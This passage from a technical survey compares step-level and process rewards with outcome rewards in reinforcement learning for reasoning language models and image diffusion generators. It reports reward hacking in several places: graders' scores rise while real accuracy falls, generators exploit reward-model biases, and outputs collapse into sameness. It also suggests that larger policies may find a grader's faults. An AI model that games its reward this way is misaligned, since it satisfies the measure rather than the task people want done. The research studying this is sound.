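Setlur and colleagues also sampled many answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. With 64 or more samples, the policy trained only on outcomes did worse than the model had before reinforcement learning, probably because its answers had become too similar. The policy trained on progress didn't show this drop, and it solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts.

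### Step scores only for right answers

A gate is a simpler safeguard. It ignores the score for the reasoning unless the final answer passes a reliable test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied one to programming, in a method first published as Posterior-GRPO. The reward is

format + tests passed + (tests passed × reasoning score)

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and a program must pass every test to count as a success. The reasoning score ranges from 0 to 1 and covers the whole chain of reasoning, not each step. With correct formatting, a failure gets exactly 1 and a success gets between 2 and 3, so the reasoning score can't lift a failure above a success.

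The gate also gives GRPO a training signal when every program in a group passes, because programs with better reasoning then get positive advantages instead of zero. However, GRPO can magnify trivial differences in the reasoning score, just as it can magnify small differences in the number of steps.

Fan and colleagues trained the grader on improved and deliberately flawed versions of the same reasoning, written by a language model. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without the grader's reasoning score, which counted only if the program passed every test. Average accuracy over nine sets of programming problems was 58.5% with the score and 54.9% without it. When the score always counted, it rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked better than always counting it, but worse than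 requiring every test to pass.

The gate discards all information from failed attempts, so a program with sound reasoning and a missing import gets the same reward as one with hopeless reasoning. Partial credit could help most on hard problems, but if every attempt in a group fails, the gate leaves only the format to learn from. The results on LiveCodeBench fit this concern. The gated score raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones, but accuracy on hard problems stayed at 9.7%. The hard set is small, though, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

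Developers can sometimes give failed attempts partial credit without a learned grader. *The Imitation Game* (2026) builds reasoning problems from working programs, so the program's intermediate results show how far a solution got before it went wrong. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalises particular lines of code using compiler messages and an automatic style checker, though it also uses a language model as a judge.

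### Rollouts instead of a grader

A developer can also avoid a learned grader by having the model finish the output several times from each of two points and comparing how often the results are right. If 30% are right from the first point and 70% from the later one, the text between them gets a credit of 0.4.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, used this idea to train LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The full method would compare many pairs of points, but a cheaper version works as follows:

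1. Generate six answers from blanks, as GRPO does anyway, and calculate the share that are right.
2. Choose a random denoising step in each answer and take the partly filled text from that step.
3. Finish the partial text again and calculate how often the results are right.
4. Subtract the first share from the second.
5. Add the difference to the answer's advantage, but only if that advantage was already positive.

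For example, if two of the six answers are right and all completions of a partial text succeed, the credit is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Removing the gate in step 5 lowered accuracy with 256-token answers from 52.0% to 41.4% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

Xie and colleagues also tried an ordinary 7-billion-parameter PRM as the training reward. It often returned invalid numbers instead of scores, and they had to replace these with zeros. On MATH, the PRM's score rose during training while accuracy fell. The table compares the three methods for answers of 256 tokens:

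| | Outcome reward only | With a PRM | With rollout comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 31.3% | Not applicable | 52.0% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 12.9% | Not applicable | 20.3% |
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| MATH | 37.2% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Seconds per training iteration | 3.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The comparison puts the PRM at a disadvantage because it was trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions. Xie and colleagues inserted a step marker every 16 denoising steps, which doesn't necessarily match where a reasoning step ends. The failure shows that a PRM trained this way doesn't transfer to diffusion text, but one trained on partly filled text might do better.

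Rollout comparisons helped far more on puzzles than on mathematics. On MATH, they did 1.2 points worse than outcome rewards when answers were 128 tokens long, better at 256 tokens, and 0.8 points worse at 512. All three differences are small for a test of 500 problems.

The faster version added about 7% to the time per iteration. Comparing all the intervals raised Countdown accuracy to 59.4%, but each iteration took 6.2 seconds. The added time would probably be larger for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time instead of filling in many blanks at once.

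These comparisons may be useful even though the policy is used to score its own progress. Training uses only a few samples, so additional rollouts can reduce the noise. The gate also changes the reward by giving extra weight to some successful answers. Setlur and colleagues' argument seems to imply that the comparisons should be useless, but it concerns averages over unlimited samples.

### Does GRPO already give credit to steps?

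*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) argues that ordinary GRPO already does a version of this comparison. When outputs in a group begin with the same words, they act as rollouts from that shared prefix.

Suppose four of eight solutions share an opening, and three of those four are correct, as is one of the other four. The group's mean reward is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so correct solutions have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. The shared opening gets +1 three times and −1 once, for a total of +2. A process reward equal to the opening's success rate, 0.75, would give it an advantage of (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5 in each of the four solutions, for the same total of +2.

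Sullivan and Koller prove that the two match whenever every token has equal weight in the loss and training updates the policy once per batch. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' proof that all tokens in an output get the same advantage, because the finer credit appears only in the sum over outputs that share a prefix.

In one training run with six outputs per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no useful overlap, but two outputs that share just their first word count as overlapping. Once an output differs from all the others, GRPO gives every remaining token the same credit, so a mistake in step 20 gets the same credit as the sound steps around it. A separate step score could still add information there.

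Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in how GRPO treats shared openings. Suppose three of six outputs share an opening and get rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each get 0.5. The outputs with that opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though the best output starts with it. This effect is three times as strong because the opening appears in three outputs.

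The proposed remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of outputs that share it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. Results for a small Llama model were mixed. The change adds about ten seconds in total to a training run.

It is less clear that GRPO's treatment of the shared opening was a mistake. That opening did lead to worse results on average, and a common opening affects more outputs than a rare one. Dividing by the number of copies probably helps by making the policy explore more, but training then no longer follows the average reward exactly.

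### Step scores and outcome rewards at equal compute

The published comparisons mostly favour adding step scores to an outcome reward. In PURE, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both beat training with known answers alone by 5.0 points, although the mixed run had answers to only a tenth of the problems. Fan and colleagues' gated score raised the average accuracy of a version of that model on three sets of mathematics problems from 48.0% to 51.5%. But part of that gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

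None of these experiments gives both methods exactly the same amount of computation. Xie and colleagues come closest, with computation differing by about 7% per iteration. Runs that used PURE's step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Even if scoring doubled the time per training step, they would take only about 60% as long. That estimate leaves out training the PRM and collecting its human labels. A fairer test would give the outcome-only run the same total computation, using the extra to generate more outputs per problem.

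*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports many failed attempts to add process rewards for logic and linear algebra. The researchers divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers. They scored the steps using judges, the values of intermediate variables and the model's uncertainty, and combined these scores with the outcome reward in different ways. None of these designs helped at any of three model sizes. Even when a score seemed sensible, it suited only one kind of task.

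In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. They suggest that too few step labels may make the scores noisy. Better graders might change the result, but the successful experiments here used policies of at most 9 billion parameters. Larger policies already solve more problems, so they have more successes to learn from when trained with outcome rewards, and they may also be better at finding a grader's faults.

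## Do scores on intermediate images help to train image generators?

Scores on intermediate images can speed up the training of image generators, but inaccurate ones can be worse than none. In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored one-step previews during training, and the generator did worse than one trained only on scores of finished images. When they completed every half-denoised image before scoring it, the generator did better.

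### Why one score for every step is a weak signal

Because Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, the step that placed four bananas gets the same credit as the step that added the texture of their skins. Savani and colleagues explain why denoising settles the layout first. In natural images, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, but the noise is equally strong at every scale. At noise level t, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pattern with spatial frequency k is

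((1 − t)/t)² / kᵅ

where α is a positive constant. If α is 2, a pattern with k = 1 is as strong as the noise at t = 0.5, while a pattern ten times finer reaches that point only at t = 0.09.

In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the final score. They used a deterministic sampler but added random noise at a single step, and made 24 images for each of 200 prompts. PickScore varied most when the noise came in the first three steps and hardly at all when it came near the end.

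*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) objects that a constant advantage gives identical feedback to very different denoising actions. This makes the feedback noisy but not necessarily biased. A good late step gets a low advantage after a bad early step and a high one after a good early step, so its average credit is about right over many images. However, averaging out the noise takes a lot of images. If ten steps contributed equally and independently to the final score, only a tenth of the variance in a step's credit would come from that step.

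He and colleagues also show that Flow-GRPO's formula gives late steps too much influence. With steps of equal length, a step's weight in the training update is proportional to √((1 − t)/t), which is 0.33 early in generation (t = 0.9) and 3 late (t = 0.1). The late step counts nine times as much, although it changes the picture far less. They correct this by multiplying each step's loss by the amount of noise the sampler adds at that step, which makes the weights equal.

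### Scoring previews

Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, gives each step its own credit:

1. Generate a group of images from the same starting noise, adding fresh noise at each step.
2. From every intermediate state, estimate the finished image in five quick deterministic substeps.
3. Score these estimates with an ordinary reward model.
4. Credit each step with the change in score from the state before it to the state after it.

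If an image's successive scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the three steps get +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. Flow-GRPO would reinforce all three if the finished image was better than average. The score changes were largest in the early steps, as expected if those steps decide the layout.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO rewards changes in score, but this does not protect training from errors in the previews. That protection is guaranteed only if each step also gets credit for all later changes, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO credits each step only with its own change. For example, if a cartoonish preview scores 0.2 too high, the step that produced it gets 0.2 too much credit and the next step gets 0.2 too little. The next step's lost credit doesn't discourage the first step from producing such previews.

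Adding all the later changes would fix this, but it would also bring back the randomness of the later steps. Savani and colleagues tried passing on a shrinking share of the later changes, but this worked no better than the simple version.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the stepwise method needed a third to a half as many training iterations as Flow-GRPO to reach the same reward. Generating and scoring the images took about twice as long per iteration, so total training time was 20% to 40% shorter. Training was also more stable with the stepwise method. On a task of writing legible text in images, Flow-GRPO broke down after about 500 steps, while the stepwise method kept improving.

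In a longer run that used GenEval's object detector as the reward, the stepwise version scored 0.87 on GenEval after 400 GPU hours. Savani and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but He and colleagues list Flow-GRPO at 0.95 after 5,600 training steps. The result is therefore evidence that the stepwise version learns faster, but it doesn't show that it can reach a higher maximum score.

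### How accurate do the previews have to be?

Deng and colleagues also reward the change in score at each step, and they varied the number of substeps used to complete the intermediate images. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU hours with one-step previews, 13 with two substeps and 19 with full completion. More substeps gave better results, even for the same number of GPU hours. Training with one-step previews gave worse results than Flow-GRPO, which uses no intermediate scores.

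Savani and colleagues likewise warn that one to three substeps give noisy scores that weaken training. However, they found little difference between two, five and eight substeps, so the number needed probably depends on the set-up.

Full completion works well because its deterministic sampler turns each intermediate state into a single finished image, which an ordinary reward model can score. The training images are still generated with fresh noise at every step, so the finished image shows what the state would lead to if the sampler added no more noise.

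Deng and colleagues also found that, with Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, the score of every image they examined fell at one of the last steps, probably because the sampler added too much noise there. They therefore adjust the noise separately for each step, raising it as long as gains and losses in score are about equally common and lowering it when one clearly outnumbers the other.

Even final images can be hard to grade during training. Savani and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves visible noise in its images, which reward models trained on clean pictures handle poorly. A cleaner sampler sped up learning with and without step scores, and training with step scores still did better.

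### Scoring the noisy state directly

Zhang and colleagues' diffusion-based reward model, DRM, scores noisy latents without needing a preview. Their training method, Step-GRPO, uses DRM at every step. The sampler takes the next step six times from the current state, each time with different noise. DRM scores the six results, and GRPO treats them as a separate group.

The table compares Step-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, which uses only the score of the finished image:

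| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| GRPO with HPSv3 as grader | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| GRPO with DRM as grader | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| Step-GRPO with DRM as grader | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

With DRM as the grader, ordinary GRPO raised the HPSv3 score by 1.12, and using step scores raised it by another 0.21. The clearer benefit was speed, as Step-GRPO took about 3.5 times fewer GPU hours than GRPO. However, this comparison uses DRM's own score, which the training was designed to raise.

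All three measures in the table are reward models, and DRM's training data came from the human-preference datasets associated with them, so the measures may share some of DRM's biases. Oddly, training on HPSv3 also produced a lower HPSv3 score than training on DRM did. The HPSv3 run had evidently not reached its limit, so the table may partly show which method learns faster.

Step-GRPO depends most on DRM in the early steps, which have the largest effect on the picture, but DRM is least reliable there. DRM's agreement with people falls to 65% when a latent is three-quarters noise. The six candidates also differ only in the noise from one step, which probably makes them harder to rank than the separate images in DRM's test. Near the end of generation, the candidates are almost identical, so GRPO can magnify trivial differences between their scores.

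However, DRM's scores on noisy latents contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues used DRM to choose the best of six candidates at every step, without training the generator, and the average HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.49. Generation took 3.4 times as long, so the natural comparison would be with choosing the best of three finished images.

### Finishing every branch

Developers can avoid grading unfinished images by branching from an intermediate state and completing every branch. He and colleagues' method, TempFlow-GRPO, does this as follows:

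1. Run the deterministic sampler up to a chosen step.
2. Make six versions of the next state, each with different random noise.
3. Complete all six without adding any more noise.
4. Score the finished images with an ordinary reward model, and use the differences as credit for the chosen step.

Differences between the six scores can come only from the noise at the chosen step. The reward model can still score the finished images incorrectly, but it never scores a blurry or noisy one.

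Branching requires more sampling. With ten steps and six branches at each, every starting noise takes 10 + 6 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 280 evaluations of the network. A group with four starting noises therefore takes 1,120, compared with 240 for 24 ordinary images. But He and colleagues found that their method raised PickScore more per GPU hour than Flow-GRPO did.

With GenEval's detector as the reward, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO at the same point. Most of that lead came from changes other than branching. In a separate comparison at 1,200 training steps, the largest improvement came from correcting the weights of the denoising steps, which requires no intermediate scores and raised the result from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching contributed about 5 percentage points, and comparing only images with the same starting noise contributed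 about 2.

BranchGRPO, a related method, also splits the branches, so the images form a tree. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes both methods as using several finished descendants of a half-denoised image to estimate how that image should change. More descendants make the estimate less dependent on chance, but each one has to be fully denoised.

### Adding known noise to a finished image

Another approach is to start with a finished image and add noise to it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, and credit the idea to earlier work. They add a known sample of noise, let the generator take one denoising step, then subtract the noise that remains. Because they know what noise they added, they don't need the generator to estimate it.

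Take the pixel from the introduction, with a clean value of 0.8, a noise value of −0.4 and a noise level of 0.75. Its current state is −0.1 and its true velocity is −1.2. Suppose the generator wrongly predicts −0.8. The ordinary preview is then

−0.1 − 0.75 × (−0.8) = 0.50

which is 0.30 too low. With the trick, the generator takes one small step, to a noise level of 0.70, which changes the state to −0.1 − 0.05 × (−0.8) = −0.06. Removing the known noise gives

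(−0.06 − 0.70 × (−0.4)) / 0.30 = 0.73

The error is now only 0.07, because the wrong velocity affected one small step instead of the whole distance to the clean image. The advantage shrinks as the noise level rises and disappears at pure noise, where the state contains no trace of the original image.

The result is sharp enough for an ordinary reward model to score, and training can adjust the generator to raise that score. The method tests how one denoising step changes an image that already exists. It can't show which of several half-denoised images will turn out best during normal generation, because nobody knows the finished image or the exact noise in advance.

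### Does repeating one reward cause reward hacking?

Image generators can exploit the reward model, although they can't pad their output as language models do, because the number of denoising steps is fixed. HPSv2.1, for example, tends to give higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues describe a prompt for a minimalist image that produced an oily, overworked one, which the reward model scored highly but a person scored low.

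When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, the reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, but accuracy on GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517. The images also became more alike. The generator drew nearly identical faces for different people, and a measure of its range of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. They call this preference mode collapse.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) blame such failures largely on repeating the final reward at every denoising step. They argue that repetition lets the generator raise its accumulated reward through shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. This explanation seems incomplete. With ten steps, every image gets ten copies of its reward, so repetition doesn't change which images score highest. It can make learning less efficient, but the reward model still determines which shortcuts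 earn a high reward.

Yan and colleagues' method uses a different reward in each of three stages:

- **Early:** the generator gets a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
- **Middle:** it gets the final image's score, plus a bonus for larger changes between previews if they improve the match with the prompt.
- **Late:** it gets a penalty for moving away from what the original generator would have drawn.

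They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this method and six others until the Aesthetic Score was close to 6.0, then compared the results on 12 other measures of preference, fidelity, variety and richness. Their method was in the top two on all 12, and no other method was in the top two on more than five. The Aesthetic Scores still varied slightly, from 5.96 to 6.07. But DPOK, an older method, had almost the same Aesthetic Score as theirs (5.959 against 5.967) and did worse on nearly every other measure. Its FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is better when lower, was 63.3, while theirs was 49.4.

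The test is stronger evidence for the method than for the idea that repetition causes hacking. The late penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point, which should limit hacking even if repetition doesn't cause it. In another experiment, with PickScore as the reward, adding a fixed exploration reward at every stage raised a measure of variety from 21.91 to 22.59. Using only the middle-stage reward gave 22.61. Most of the gain in variety may therefore come from encouraging exploration rather than from limiting the final reward to the middle steps.

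Step scores don't prevent hacking either, because they still come from a reward model. Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and tested it on a separate set of prompts:

| | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, the training reward | 22.34 | 23.53 | 24.55 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.92 | 6.35 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
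| DeQA, a measure of image quality | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

Step scores raised the first three measures well above Flow-GRPO's level but removed its gain in image quality. With GenEval's detector as the reward, quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with Flow-GRPO and to 3.83 with step scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking in some tasks. More efficient training may simply lead the generator to exploit the reward model's faults sooner.

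### What people and independent checks show

Ratings by people confirm that image generators can lose variety in training. Chen and colleagues asked 20 people which of five generators best produced the variety that a set of prompts requested. Untrained FLUX got 18.2% of the votes for style and 26.7% for lighting and colour, while the version trained with Flow-GRPO got 8.6% and 7.7%. Their own method got the most votes, with 37.3% and 33.7%. It also got 48.2% of the votes for the best image overall in a blind comparison on 100 ordinary prompts.

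These votes don't show how much the known-noise trick helped, because Chen and colleagues also corrected the reward model's bias. They did this by learning an adjustment to its representation of the prompt that works like adding the word "realistic" to the prompt. They also trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO, which gave it less opportunity to drift. SRPO, one of the earlier methods that used the trick, also trained for 20 steps and came second for variety of faces and styles, with about 23% of the votes.

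In Yan and colleagues' study, raters preferred images from the team's method to those from FLUX trained with Flow-GRPO. But the team's method still uses the final image's score in the middle stage, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of grading unfinished images.

The main comparisons of step scores with final scores use automated measures. The most independent is by Savani and colleagues, who trained on PickScore and tested on GenEval, whose object detector played no part in the training. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with final scores (Flow-GRPO) and to 0.71 with step scores, mostly because of better counting and positioning. Those runs used guidance, a standard technique that makes the generator follow the prompt more closely. Without it, both methods raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.60.
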